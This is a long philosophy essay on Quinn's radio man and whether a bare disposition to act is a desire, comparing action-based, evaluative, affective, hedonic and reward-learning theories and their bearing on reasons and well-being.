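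Copp and Sobel conclude that the man on the thin reading has no desire because he lacks a rich enough set of dispositions, rather than because he sees nothing good in turning on radios. To test this, they give him favourable thoughts and change nothing else. His arm still shoots out, but now he keeps thinking how nice it would be if all the radios were on. They say this sounds like an obsession, or even the effect of a brain tumour, and that he might seek treatment for it and insist that he has no desire to turn on radios.

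The test isn't quite fair, because the man doesn't believe these thoughts and would like to be rid of them. A better test would be a man who is sincerely charmed by the idea of a glowing, chattering radio, because it is much harder to deny that he wants the radio on.

Copp and Sobel also argue that desires don't require any thought about what is good. A baby wants its mother to cuddle it long before it has any idea of goodness, and a pet cat has desires too. They suggest that the radio man seems different partly because he is an adult. People expect adults to control strange urges, and to explain a strange want by connecting it to another, such as a wish to hear music. But everyone has some desires that they can't explain by another desire. Copp and Sobel mention the desires to be healthy, to be clean and to avoid silence, as well as whims, when a person just feels like doing something.

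The baby is good evidence that a creature can have desires without the concept of goodness, but weaker evidence that a bare disposition is enough for a desire, because the baby enjoys a cuddle and cries when its mother puts it down. A baby more like the radio man would use every means it had to get into its mother's arms and be indifferent once it got there, and it is far less obvious that this baby would want a cuddle.

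Smithies and Weiss deny that the radio man wants radios on, even on the thick reading, where he goes looking for them and acts intentionally. They put his state in a broader category of *motivational states*, which combine with representations of the world to produce behavior in both conscious and unconscious creatures. So two people could agree about everything the man does and still disagree about whether he has a desire.

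### "I have no desire to"

Oddie's radio man says that he doesn't want radios to be on, and Oddie thinks it a bit perverse to insist that he does. Copp and Sobel explain such denials by looking at ex-smokers, who often say they have no desire to smoke even when they feel an urge to. Copp and Sobel take them to mean that they don't endorse the urge. If the radio man said the same, they would ask what he was doing when he intentionally turned on one radio after another. Pineda-Oliva treats the denial in much the same way. In his example, an addict who detests taking drugs wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

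People can also be wrong about what moves them. Copp and Sobel borrow Smith's example of a vain man who goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand where he can look at himself in a mirror. He would sincerely deny that this is why he goes there.

So people can want things that they say they don't want. But in each of these examples, we have some reason apart from the person's behavior to say that he has a desire. The ex-smoker and the addict feel a craving, and the vain man presumably enjoys looking at himself. Oddie's man has no craving for radios and gets nothing from them, so his denial is harder to dismiss. In Quinn's original case, though, the man doesn't deny anything, so a defender of the action-based theory has no denial to explain away.

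### The man who makes noise

Pineda-Oliva has another explanation of why the case seems so strange. He thinks that what puzzles readers is an action with no further purpose. Aristotle recognised that people do some things for their own sake, and Pineda-Oliva gives the example of following a bird's flight. When we ask why someone did something, we usually expect to hear what it was meant to achieve, and we are a little baffled to learn that it had no further aim. But "because he wanted to" is still a good explanation of why someone followed the bird. Pineda-Oliva thinks that the radio man's disposition explains and rationalizes what he does in the same way.

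Pineda-Oliva supports this by changing the example. Suppose the demon gives the man a disposition to be in noisy places. When he steps into a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, starts singing, or does all three at once. Pineda-Oliva expects readers to agree that the man is acting for a purpose, and that he has this purpose because he wants to live with noise. The disposition has the same bizarre origin, but attributing a desire to him no longer seems odd.

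The explanation doesn't quite fit Quinn's man, because turning the knob is only a means of getting the radio on. If a friend turns the radio on first, he has nothing left to do, whereas a birdwatcher whose friend follows the bird's flight instead has missed what he wanted to do.

An action done purely for its own sake would be an awkward example for a belief-guided theory, since beliefs about means would do little to explain it. Sinhababu doubts that when someone simply wants to move his hand, the belief that he would move his hand by moving his hand helps to explain what he does.

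The noise example differs from Quinn's in two other ways that could explain why it seems less strange. The man who makes noise has many ways of getting what he is after, and would presumably think of more if someone closed the windows. Quinn mentions only one result and doesn't say how the man achieves it. The noise example therefore makes the thick reading much easier to picture, and a defender of the action-based theory can fairly count this in its favour.

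The other difference is that people often like noise, because it can make an empty house feel less lonely or drown out the neighbours. Copp and Sobel include the desire to avoid silence in their list of ordinary basic desires, and Scanlon, in retelling Quinn's case, specifies that the man does not want to avoid silence. A reader who hears that someone can't enter a quiet room without opening the windows will naturally assume that the quiet bothers him, so Pineda-Oliva's example restores the kind of intelligible aim that Quinn removed.

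To keep the example bare, we would have to add that the man doesn't like noise, doesn't mind quiet, and feels no relief when he hears the traffic. He would still be acting for a purpose. But he would be about as strange as the radio man, and anyone who denied that the radio man had a desire would probably deny that this man had one. Pineda-Oliva infers the man's desire from his purpose, and critics of the action-based theory reject that inference.

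A better test would keep the variety of means but use an aim nobody is likely to share. Suppose the demon disposes a man to make sure all the spoons around him point north. He carries a compass, arrives early at restaurants, rearranges his friends' kitchen drawers and argues with waiters who tidy up after him. Most people who knew him would say he wanted the spoons to point north, even if they couldn't imagine why.

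This is some evidence for the action-based theory, and better evidence than the noisy room provides. It isn't conclusive, because a man who argues with waiters about spoons seems to care about them, and it is hard to imagine him making all that effort without some feeling motivating him.

Pineda-Oliva, in a related doubt about the original case, wonders whether even a demon could give someone such a complex disposition without also making him think that turning on radios is good in some vague sense. If not, nobody could be like the radio man, so he is no counterexample to the action-based theory. But then having such a disposition would require seeing something good in its object, which is much of what defenders of the guise of the good believe.

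## What the radio man might lack

Philosophers who deny that the radio man wants radios on usually think he lacks something, but they disagree about what. He might lack a tendency to see reasons for turning radios on, an impression that doing so would be good, a feeling of attraction, any liking for the result, or a certain kind of learning. We can compare these proposals by giving him each of these things in turn, changing nothing else, and asking whether he now wants radios on. If he does, the addition may be what he lacked, though it may also have changed something else about him.

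### Seeing reasons

Scanlon proposes that the man sees no reason to turn radios on. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, he writes that a person desires something in the *directed-attention sense* if her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. A woman who wants a new bicycle in this sense keeps thinking how light the new frames are, and the lightness strikes her as a reason to buy one.

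Something can strike a person as a reason without her believing that it is one. As Copp and Sobel explain the account, an ex-smoker may be quite confident that she has no good reason to smoke, but something about a cigarette can still seem like a reason. She needn't have this thought at every moment, as long as she tends to have it. But she does need some evaluative idea, however vague, under which the cigarette appeals to her.

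Scanlon also thinks that this part of a desire does all the motivating. A thirsty man is moved to drink by taking the pleasure of relieving his thirst as a reason to drink. The radio man takes nothing as a reason, so on this view his urge doesn't motivate him, and Copp and Sobel infer that he doesn't turn on radios intentionally. That is hard to believe of a man who looks for radios and plans how to turn them on.

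Scanlon thinks the radio man lacks favourable thoughts. If we add them, he may only turn into Copp and Sobel's obsessive man, who has such thoughts and can still insist that he isn't even tempted. This counts against the claim that the thoughts are enough for a desire. Scanlon could drop that claim and say instead, as Copp and Sobel suggest, that the thoughts are one of several dispositions that together make up a desire. The radio man could then still lack a desire because he lacks the thoughts.

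Copp and Sobel's baby and cat are a problem even for the repaired account, because neither has any idea of a reason. Scanlon accepts that some urges involve no concepts, but he doesn't think they are what people ordinarily mean by desires. Yet people ordinarily say that a baby wants its mother. Scanlon also claims only that seeing something good is essential to "the most common cases of desire". Copp and Sobel point out that this allows for less common cases in which it isn't essential, and the radio man could be one of them.

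The man seems to lack something more than attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. She will notice people discussing the game, although their conversation is no reason for Ohio State to win. If the radio man noticed radios in the same way, he would seem no closer to seeing anything in them. Mark Schroeder proposes that desires dispose people to be moved by considerations that strike them as salient. Smithies and Weiss object that the thought of radios upstairs might grab the man's attention and make him go up there without his feeling at all positive about going.

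So if Scanlon's addition makes a difference, it is probably because of the favourable light. Kalderon, in *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, borrows Scanlon's account to explain moral attitudes, and he treats directed attention as a kind of feeling. When someone accepts a moral claim, certain features of a situation become vivid to her and look like reasons, and for Kalderon that is all the feeling is. On his reading, a man to whom the silence vividly looked like a reason would already feel differently about radios. Copp and Sobel's obsessive man, whose favourable thoughts stir no feeling in him, might not have everything Scanlon had in mind.

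### Appearing good

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good. The appearance is more like a perception than a belief. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and a holiday can similarly look good to someone who believes it would be a mistake.

Stampe argues for this from what people can consistently say. A woman can say that she believes a trip to the dentist is good but that it doesn't seem good to her, meaning she doesn't want to go. Stampe thinks she can't consistently say that she wants to go although it doesn't seem good to her. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the radio man has a desire, because on their view he could truly say that he wants to turn on radios although it doesn't seem good to him.

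A better argument adds the appearance to the radio man's case. Many people can't pass a crooked picture without straightening it. They have no further purpose, and they may agree that it doesn't matter, but the picture looks better to them straight. Suppose a radio looks better to the man when it is on. He behaves just as he did before, but it is now easy to believe that he wants the radio on. This favours Stampe and Oddie. However, crooked pictures also bother most people who straighten them, so we may be persuaded by that feeling rather than by the appearance.

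Animals cause some difficulty here too. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that they represent anything as good, even perceptually. One answer is that the goodness lies in how a desire presents its object, not in what it presents. A child who believes that it is raining takes this to be true without needing the idea of truth, and a rat might likewise take escape to be good without any idea of goodness. Smithies and Weiss count Sergio Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good* (2007) among the works that distinguish desire from belief in this way, by its force rather than its content.

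Pineda-Oliva asks what it means to take something to be good in this sense. If this state is defined by its causes and effects, he argues, the effects will have to include moving the person to act. The state will then hardly differ from the disposition that the action-based theory describes, which the radio man already has. If the state is defined by how it feels, then the radio man lacks a feeling.

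Another objection comes from Pineda-Oliva's employee, who no longer wants to ask for a raise once she has asked. If her desire were simply the appearance, it should last as long as having asked seems good to her. The same problem arises for the radio man with the added appearance, because he leaves a radio alone once it is on, even though it still looks better to him on than off.

Oddie replies by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A person *thinly* desires something if it appears better to her than its absence, and a thin desire can continue after she gets the thing. She *prospectively* desires it if she is also at least somewhat uncertain whether she has it or will get it. Oddie says that only prospective desires lead to action. They end when the person learns that she has what she wanted, because she is no longer uncertain.

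Pineda-Oliva answers that all desires end in this way, and that Oddie gets the right result for prospective desires only by defining them to fit. He adds that preferring something is different from wanting it, since someone choosing between two things she dislikes can prefer one without wanting either. The complaint about definitions seems weak, because hope also requires uncertainty and we don't think this makes hope an artificial category. The point about preference is stronger, since a patient who would rather lose a toe than a foot doesn't, in any ordinary sense, want to lose a toe.

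Federico Lauria tries to avoid the problem by holding that what we desire appears to us as something that *ought* to be so. This fits the crooked picture fairly well. In his view, an obligation ends when someone meets it, so once Sam has answered a question, he no longer has to answer it. Pineda-Oliva replies that a rule against smoking in class still applies when nobody is smoking.

Even if Pineda-Oliva is right on all these points, he has shown only that an appearance of goodness isn't the whole of a desire. A desire might consist of an appearance together with a disposition to act, and end when the disposition ends. The radio man would then lack a desire, because he has the disposition without the appearance.

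### Felt attraction

Smithies and Weiss think the man lacks a feeling. On their *affective theory*, a person has a basic desire for something if she feels, or is disposed to feel, positively about the prospect of it or negatively about the prospect of its absence.

Smithies and Weiss call the positive or negative side of a feeling its *valence*. When a massage goes on too long, it can turn from pleasant to unpleasant. The sensation is the same, but its valence has changed. Fear of a barking dog and anger at it feel quite different, but both are negative. These feelings are always about something, and even a general gloom is about things at large. Smithies and Weiss leave open whether a frightened person's feeling represents the dog as bad or represents it in a negative way, though they lean towards the latter.

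The urge in Scanlon's version of the case may not be enough for a desire because, like an urge to vomit, it might have no positive valence. If the radio man felt that kind of urge to turn the knob, he would have a new experience without making it any clearer that he had a desire. But if the thought of the radio coming on appealed to him, he would be like the Radiowoman, and hardly anyone would deny that she wants it on.

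The theory includes dispositions because people have many desires they aren't feeling at the moment. Smithies and Weiss give the example of someone who can't stand tomatoes and avoids them at a salad bar while deep in conversation. She feels no revulsion just then, but she would if she thought about eating one.

Daniel Friedrich thinks that the distinctive experience of desire is a feeling that one must have something. Pineda-Oliva objects that a sleeping woman can want to visit Canada without feeling anything of the kind. Friedrich can reply that a desire only disposes her to have the feeling, but Pineda-Oliva thinks that a defender of the action-based theory could happily accept this. That would be a significant concession, because the radio man's state would then be a desire only if he, too, were disposed to feel that he must have the radio on, and nothing in Quinn's description suggests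 that he is.

Smithies and Weiss use the hungry animal and Huckleberry Finn to show that reasons don't require beliefs about value. The two cases illustrate desire at least as well. The animal feels drawn to food and wants it, and Huck feels sympathy for Jim and wants him to escape, so in both cases the desire accompanies the feeling.

These are good examples against the view that a desire is a belief about value, but not against the action-based theory, because the animal also heads for the food and Huck does help Jim. To show that feelings matter more than dispositions to act, Smithies and Weiss need cases in which a creature has one without the other.

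### Liking the result and liking the idea

Smith suggests that the radio man lacks a liking for the result, which people generally have when they are disposed to make things a certain way. Since Smith argues elsewhere that the man's state is a desire, he may mean only that liking the result would make it a normal desire.

As Smithies and Weiss point out, liking something when it happens is different from feeling attracted to it beforehand. People look forward to retirement and then find it dull, or dread a party and then enjoy it. Suppose the man still feels no attraction to the idea of a radio being on, but is pleasantly surprised whenever one comes on. We wouldn't say that a guest who dreads every party wanted to go just because she was going to enjoy it, and the man is like her. He might learn to expect the pleasure, but if he then turned on radios to get it, his drive would no longer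 be basic.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies looks for the pleasure at an earlier point. He starts with a theory drawn from Galen Strawson, on which to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when one believes it is so, or displeased when one believes it isn't. The theory is consistent with some disappointments. Depression might stop a woman from enjoying a game she wanted to watch, but it could be blocking her disposition to enjoy the game rather than removing it.

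Charlotte is a harder case. She wants to see a game of bossaball, an unusual sport, but only because she doesn't know whether she ever will. If she found out either way, she would lose interest at once. So she wants to see a game but isn't disposed to feel pleased when she believes that she will.

Smithies concludes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in what one imagines when one imagines having it, or displeasure when one imagines not having it. The greater the pleasure, the stronger the desire. Charlotte enjoys imagining a game while she is unsure of seeing one, so on this view she wants to see one.

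In his earlier paper with Weiss, Smithies argued that feelings of attraction aren't always pleasurable, because unrequited love can be intensely painful. He now thinks such love mixes pleasure and pain. Helena, in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, takes pleasure in imagining that Demetrius loves her, and it pains her that he doesn't.

If we add this pleasure to the radio man, he becomes easy to understand. He imagines the silent radio playing, likes what he imagines, and turns it on. The pleasure has to be in what he imagines. If thinking about radios merely gave him a pleasant tingle in his toes, that wouldn't make him want them on. This requirement also helps with horror films, since Smithies thinks viewers enjoy the fear or disgust they feel at the gruesome events, not the events themselves.

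Daydreams are a harder case. Smithies considers someone who enjoys fantasizing about leaving his work and family to live alone in the woods. He says this person does want to live in the woods, but not enough to do it. That may be true of some daydreamers, but others seem to enjoy the idea only because it is safely imaginary, and would lose interest if a friend offered them a cabin. Smithies could say that they have a fragile desire like Charlotte's, but his theory would then imply that almost every pleasant fantasy involves a desire.

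Michael Smith objects that theories like this make pleasure the only thing that motivates anyone. Smithies replies that parents can take pleasure in caring for their children without doing it for the pleasure. This seems right, since enjoying the thought of something is different from pursuing the enjoyment.

People who act without any pleasure are a harder case for Smithies. Fred Feldman describes a follower of Kant who wants to do his duty for its own sake but doesn't enjoy doing it. Smithies answers that if this man takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing his duty, he has no desire to do it, and does it because he believes it is right. Smithies therefore has to give up the Humean theory of motivation, on which every action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it.

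Accounting for the radio man requires an even bigger departure from that theory. Feldman's man believes that what he is doing is right. If the radio man acts intentionally, as Smithies and Weiss assume, he does so without a desire or a favourable belief. Smithies therefore has to allow that some third kind of state can lead to intentional action.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers defends a similar theory on scientific grounds. He says that when someone thinks about doing something, parts of the brain that assess value respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. On his view, a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with this pleasure built in, along with an automatic urge to move that leads to action unless the person holds it back.

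In these terms, the radio man seems to have the urge without the pleasure. But Carruthers thinks pleasure can also be unconscious, as when the brain receives signals from the gut about sugar and fat. A man who felt nothing about radios might then still have the kind of pleasure that makes a state a desire, and he couldn't tell by introspection.

### Learning from reward

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive *reward-based learning*, an unconscious process in which a reward strengthens whatever led to it. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting becomes more likely to sit. On Schroeder's theory, the dog desires biscuits because representing a biscuit has this effect on its learning, and it would desire them even if it didn't enjoy them.

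Quinn doesn't mention learning, and his remark that there is nothing more to the state suggests that radios don't reward the man in this way. Suppose he finds a radio with three unmarked buttons. He tries them all, and the last one turns it on. Quinn's man may remember which button it was. Now suppose that seeing the radio come on also sets off a learning signal, which he neither enjoys nor notices, and that this signal strengthens his tendency to press buttons like that one. Few people would say that adding this signal gives him a desire when he had none before.

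Schroeder wouldn't expect them to, because he doesn't think learning is part of what people mean by "desire". People who want something typically try to get it, enjoy the thought of it, and keep thinking about it. Schroeder argues that these effects have a common cause, the brain system that releases dopamine, and that this system produces a learning signal. Chemists discovered what water is in a similar way, and nobody could have worked it out by thinking about the word. Carolyn Morillo also identifies desire with the activity of this system, but she thinks the activity is pleasure.

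If Schroeder is right, we can't tell from what the radio man does, or even from how he feels, whether he has a desire. That depends on what is causing his behaviour. He might try to turn on radios without having the desire that usually causes such behaviour, as a person can have a rash without having measles.

The theory implies that a creature could have desires even if it could not move or feel, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people will probably find this outlandish. Schroeder can reply that scientific discoveries often seem outlandish too, but he needs the brain evidence to be strong, because ordinary judgements about cases give his theory little support.

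### Feeling without acting

Strawson's Weather Watchers are nearly the radio man's opposite. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts and feelings, but they can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to. If they enjoy the thought of sunshine and hate the thought of rain, it seems natural to say they want the sun to come out, but the action-based theory implies that they don't.

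The theory allows for ordinary cases of helplessness. Pineda-Oliva says someone can want the temperature to drop when she can do nothing about it, because she would try to lower it if she came to believe that she could. But this explanation doesn't apply to the Weather Watchers, who have no such disposition.

A defender of the theory might doubt they are really so passive. Smithies imagines them coming to believe that they can influence the weather by prayer. If they would then pray for sun, they are disposed to do something after all, even if only in their heads. If they wouldn't, it is less obvious that they want sun. Smithies thinks they could still want it and simply fail to act on their desire.

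In Lauria's more human example, depression has left Romeo without any disposition to act, but he still strongly wants Juliet to do well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. Yet the family of a severely depressed man may well believe that he still cares how they are doing, although he does nothing for them, and this doesn't sound like nonsense. The dispositional theory could easily explain his caring if the depression were only blocking his disposition to help them. But Lauria stipulates that Romeo's disposition is gone altogether, which makes the example a real challenge to the theory but also harder to judge.

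David Lewis's madman feels pain as other people do, but the pain doesn't motivate him at all to get rid of it. In Smithies's version, the man holds his hand over a flame, finds the pain as awful as anyone would, and is motivated to keep his hand there. On the action-based theory, he wants the pain to continue. Smithies thinks he wants it to stop, as everyone else would, and most readers will probably agree.

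This is good evidence that a strong feeling can be enough for a desire, but weaker evidence that a mere disposition isn't enough. People often have conflicting desires, so the madman might want the pain to stop and also, in some strange way, want to keep his hand where it is. Smithies argues that he lacks this second desire because he has no reason to prolong the pain, but a reader who separates desires from reasons needn't accept that argument.

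Lewis thought that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the usual role of pain in other people. A defender of the action-based theory could say similarly that the madman wants the pain to stop because he is in a state that makes most people try to stop it. Whether the radio man has a desire would then depend on what his state does in other people, but as far as anyone knows, nobody else has it.

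### The radio man, the infant and the Weather Watcher

The theories differ less about the radio man than about the baby who wants a cuddle and the Weather Watcher who enjoys the thought of sunshine.

| To desire something is… | Radio man | Infant | Weather Watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Yes, if his beliefs guide him | Yes, if it reaches or cries for its mother | No |
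| for one's attention to keep turning to apparent reasons for it | No | Not until it has some evaluative idea | Yes |
| for it to appear good | No | Yes, if this takes no idea of goodness | Yes |
| to be disposed to feel attracted to it | No | Yes | Yes |
| to be disposed to like having it | No | Yes | Yes |
| to be disposed to feel pleasure in imagining it | No | Only if it can imagine a cuddle | Yes |
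| to use representations of it in reward-based learning | Only if radios coming on drive his learning | Probably | Only if sunshine drives its learning |

The baby is awkward for Smithies's newer theory. He thinks some simple creatures have likes and dislikes but no desires, because they can't imagine things being different. A newborn that cries when its mother puts it down may be such a creature. Smithies says many animals can imagine things by picturing them, and older babies may be able to as well. But it would be surprising if we couldn't say that a crying newborn wanted a cuddle until we knew whether it could picture one. The theory he developed with Weiss may do better, if a baby can feel drawn to its mother without picturing anything.

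Schroeder's theory is hard to apply to the Weather Watcher, which has no behaviour for a reward to strengthen. Sunshine might still reward habits of thought, such as paying attention to the bright part of the sky.

Someone who is sure that the baby has a desire but doubts that the radio man and the Weather Watcher do could hold that a desire requires both a disposition to act and a positive feeling. Smithies calls theories of this kind impure motivational theories. Sinhababu's is one of them, since it requires a desire to cause pleasure as well as action. On such a theory, the radio man has no desire because he has only the disposition, and the Weather Watcher has none because it has only the feeling, while the baby has both.

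## From having no reason to having no desire

Quinn was sure that the radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but not whether he wants them on. Smithies and Weiss think that the answer about reasons settles the question about desire. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Every basic desire gives the person who has it some reason to act.
2. The radio man's state gives him no reason to act.
3. So the radio man's state is not a basic desire.

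The state can't be an instrumental desire either, because Quinn stipulates that it is basic. If both premises are true, the man has no desire to turn on radios.

But someone who is confident that the man wants radios on, as Pineda-Oliva is, can use the same link between desires and reasons to conclude that he has a reason. To answer this, Smithies and Weiss need to support that link without relying on the radio man case.

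### Why basic desires might always give reasons

They find this support in David Lewis's method for defining mental states. We collect the platitudes about desire, the things that everyone takes for granted, such as that a woman who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will tend to go there. A desire is then whatever state fits these platitudes. Smithies and Weiss point out that not all the platitudes are about causes. People also take for granted that wanting a beer makes it at least somewhat sensible to go to the fridge. A definition that mentions only what desires cause leaves out this part of the ordinary concept, and nothing in Lewis's method justifies leaving it out.

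They apply the claim only to basic desires, because other desires often give no reasons of their own. Someone who wants to avoid a neighbour because of paranoid beliefs about him gets no reason from this desire. If her beliefs are well founded, they already give her a reason to avoid him, and counting the desire as well would count the same reason twice. A basic desire doesn't depend on beliefs in this way, so neither problem arises.

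This makes a good case that giving reasons is part of the ordinary picture of desire, but it is less clear that a state must give reasons to be a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes holistic theories, including Lewis's, on which a state is a desire if it has enough of the features that people associate with desire. It lists eight such features, and the radio man clearly has only the disposition to act. A holistic theorist may well conclude that he has no desire because his state lacks so many of these features. But a state with most of the other features could be a desire even if it gave no reason.

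Smithies and Weiss also treat the two halves of the concept differently. Since they think Lewis's madman wants his pain to stop, they must hold that a desire can fail to motivate but can't fail to give a reason. If Lewis's method doesn't favour causes over reasons, it doesn't support giving reasons priority either.

They rely here on a comparison with perception. Seeing a cup on the table gives someone a reason to believe it is there, though she has no reasons for seeing it. They suggest that basic desires give reasons for action in the same way. These desires are neither rational nor irrational, and a person can have conflicting ones without fault, just as a stick in water can look bent and feel straight.

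The comparison can also work against them. They hold that the super-blindsighter's unconscious perception gives him no reason for his beliefs, but they still call it perception. By the same reasoning, the radio man's state could be a desire that gives him no reason for his actions.

### A desire that gives no reason

Many philosophers would accept that result, because they doubt that desires give people reasons. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, argues that no desires do. Whatever makes an aim worth achieving gives a person a reason to want it and to pursue it, and she would have a reason to pursue it even if she didn't want it. Chang (2004), in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, illustrates this kind of view with a trip to the shop for ice cream. The reason to go is the pleasure of eating the ice cream, and that pleasure doesn't come from wanting it, just as exercise can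 be pleasant for someone whose friends had to drag her to the gym.

Parfit accepts that some reasons depend on desires. If a woman wants to hear a song, hearing it may please her, and missing it may distress or distract her. But he says her reason is then the pleasure or the distress, not the desire itself. The radio man gets no pleasure from having a radio on and feels no distress when one is off. On this view, he could have a genuine desire and no reason to act on it. He would be unusual only because most people's desires have something else in their favour.

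Jonathan Dancy similarly says that if doing something is silly, wanting to do it doesn't make it less silly. Smithies and Weiss reply that they are asking what is rational given a person's own information, and that feeling drawn to something gives her some reason to believe it has value, even if it has none. Parfit also separates reasons from rationality. In his example, a man who jumps into a canal because he wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire acts rationally, though he has no reason to jump. But Parfit thinks that rationality depends on a person's beliefs, so he wouldn't accept that a basic desire can make an act rational by itself.

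T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz are less sweeping. Chris Heathwood notes that Scanlon leaves room for desires to give reasons in "special, rather trivial cases", and that Raz calls wants "very peculiar reasons". But Smithies and Weiss's argument requires every basic desire to give a reason. Scanlon, Raz, Dancy and Parfit therefore can't use it to show that the radio man has no desire, even if they agree with Quinn that the man has no reason. Quinn probably couldn't have used it either, since he held that what makes an act sensible is the thought that it leads to something good.

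These philosophers would need a different argument, and Scanlon has one, because he thinks people with desires see apparent reasons for what they want. Another possible argument starts from the premise, which Tanyi examines in *Reason and Desire*, that people hold their desires for reasons. A man with toothache wants to see a dentist because his tooth hurts. The desire passes this reason on but adds nothing to it. If all desires are like this, the radio man's state isn't a desire, because he has no reasons for being in it. But then nobody has any basic desires in Smithies and Weiss's sense, which is hard to believe of someone who just feels like a swim. Tanyi reports that Chang rejects the premise for a similar reason, citing *affective* desires, which involve feelings such as attraction.

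According to Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Chang also holds that only affective desires give reasons. So on Chang's view, the radio man could have a desire of another kind, which gives him no reason. Smithies and Weiss agree with Chang that feelings of attraction give people reasons and that mere motivation doesn't. They may disagree with Chang only about whether to call mere motivation a desire. Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, disagrees with all three more substantially, suggesting that feelings of attraction matter because of their function and not because of how they feel.

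### Senses of "desire"

If people can agree about everything except whether to use the word "desire", perhaps the word has more than one sense. Heathwood argues that it does, using an example from Justin Gosling. A man who longs to go for a walk hears that a friend is badly depressed, and with a sinking heart he goes to comfort him instead. The man says he didn't want to visit his friend at all. Yet nobody forced him to go, so it also seems he must have wanted to go more than he wanted a walk. Heathwood thinks both statements are true, in different senses of "want".

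Parfit had a shorter argument for the ambiguity of "want". A woman planning a day out can tell a friend that she doesn't want them to do what she wants, but what he wants. This is less convincing, because she may have a wish of her own and a stronger wish to please him, and both could be wants of the same kind.

Wayne Davis calls the two senses *appetitive* and *volitive*. As Heathwood explains, we find the objects of our appetitive desires appealing. Volitive desires are a better guide to what we will do. They rest on reasons, respond to our judgements of value, and are present whenever we intend something. Gosling's man has an appetitive desire for a walk and a volitive desire to visit his friend. Nothing about radios appeals to Quinn's radio man, so he has no appetitive desire. If he intends to turn one on, he must have a volitive desire, but it doesn't rest on any reason or judgement,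 as such desires usually do. Eric Marcus divides desires into those connected with appetite and pleasure and those connected with judgements of what is good, and the radio man's state doesn't seem to belong to either group.

The radio man fits better into Heathwood's own division between two senses of "desire". The *behavioural* sense matches the action-based theory. A person wants something in the *genuine-attraction* sense if it appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it. The radio man wants radios on in the behavioural sense only. He fits into Smithies and Weiss's scheme in roughly the same way, except that they call his state a motivational state and keep the word "desire" for something narrower.

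Heathwood doesn't think it matters whether we talk about two kinds of desire or about one kind measured in two ways, by how much it influences what a person does and by how strongly she feels it. If we talk about one kind, the radio man has a desire that he doesn't feel at all.

### What people use the concept for

Whether the radio man's state counts as a desire may depend on what we want to use the concept of desire for. We use it to predict what someone will do, to justify actions, to judge how well someone's life is going, and to decide what someone deserves praise or blame for.

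The state lets us predict most of what a desire would. If we know about it and what the man believes about the radios nearby, we can work out where he will go and roughly what it would take to stop him. But we would also expect a man who wanted a radio on to be pleased when a friend mended it and annoyed when someone broke it, and the radio man would be neither.

If Quinn is right, the radio man's functional state can't justify what he does, and it doesn't seem to give other people reasons either. Suppose he is ill in bed and can't reach the radio. His nurse would have a reason to turn it on for him if he wanted some music, but it is hard to see what reason she would have if he were only in that functional state.

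According to the *desire-satisfaction theory* of well-being, what is good for people is getting what they want. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, it is enough for the desired thing to happen, even if the person never learns of it. If the radio man's state counts as a desire, the theory implies that each extra radio turned on makes his life a little better. A well-wisher could then do him a lot of good by filling his house with silent radios for him to turn on, which is very hard to believe.

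Parfit had already raised this sort of problem with an imaginary drug. In his example, he offers to improve someone's life by addicting her to the drug, so that she wakes every morning with a strong desire for an injection, which he always supplies. Neither the injection nor its effects are pleasant or painful. As Heathwood describes the case, the desire would become extremely painful if she had to wait more than an hour, so the injection at least spares her pain, a benefit the radio man doesn't get from turning on a radio.

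Parfit's solution was to count only *global* desires, which are about all or a large part of a person's life. The radio man may have no global desire about radios. But Heathwood objects that some people live from day to day without forming any global desires, and things can still go well or badly for them. He suggests counting only desires in the genuine-attraction sense. On this view, the radio man doesn't benefit from a radio's being on, but the Radiowoman can, because she is drawn to the prospect of its being on. Lin, in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, similarly argues that a desire bears on someone's welfare only if something about its object attracts that person.

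One of Heathwood's arguments for excluding the radio man's state is that benefits give people reasons, so if the man has no reason to turn on a radio, turning it on can't benefit him. This won't persuade anyone who rejects Quinn's verdict, but Heathwood also has an example from Fred Feldman that doesn't depend on it. Lois is showing some children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say it would be horrible to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, but feels no fear, because she knows dinosaurs are extinct. In the behavioural sense she now has a very strong desire not to be eaten by one, since she would do almost anything to avoid it. She gets what she wants, but her day is no better than if she had heard nothing. This is good evidence that satisfying a behavioural desire can fail to benefit a person at all, however strong the desire is.

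Lois doesn't have to do anything to get what she wants, so Heathwood also considers a being who plays chess to win but doesn't care at all about winning, much like the computer Deep Blue. He thinks that winning does this being no good, except perhaps in the way sunshine is good for a plant. He admits that achievement might be good for it even if getting what it wants is not. The same could be true of a radio man who became brilliant at repairing old radios. But then his life would be better because of his skill, and flicking a switch would add nothing.

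Suppose Quinn's radio man turns on a radio in a hospital ward at night and wakes the patients. He knows what he is doing, and on Quinn's description other considerations can stop him. This seems enough to blame him, even if he didn't really want the radio on.

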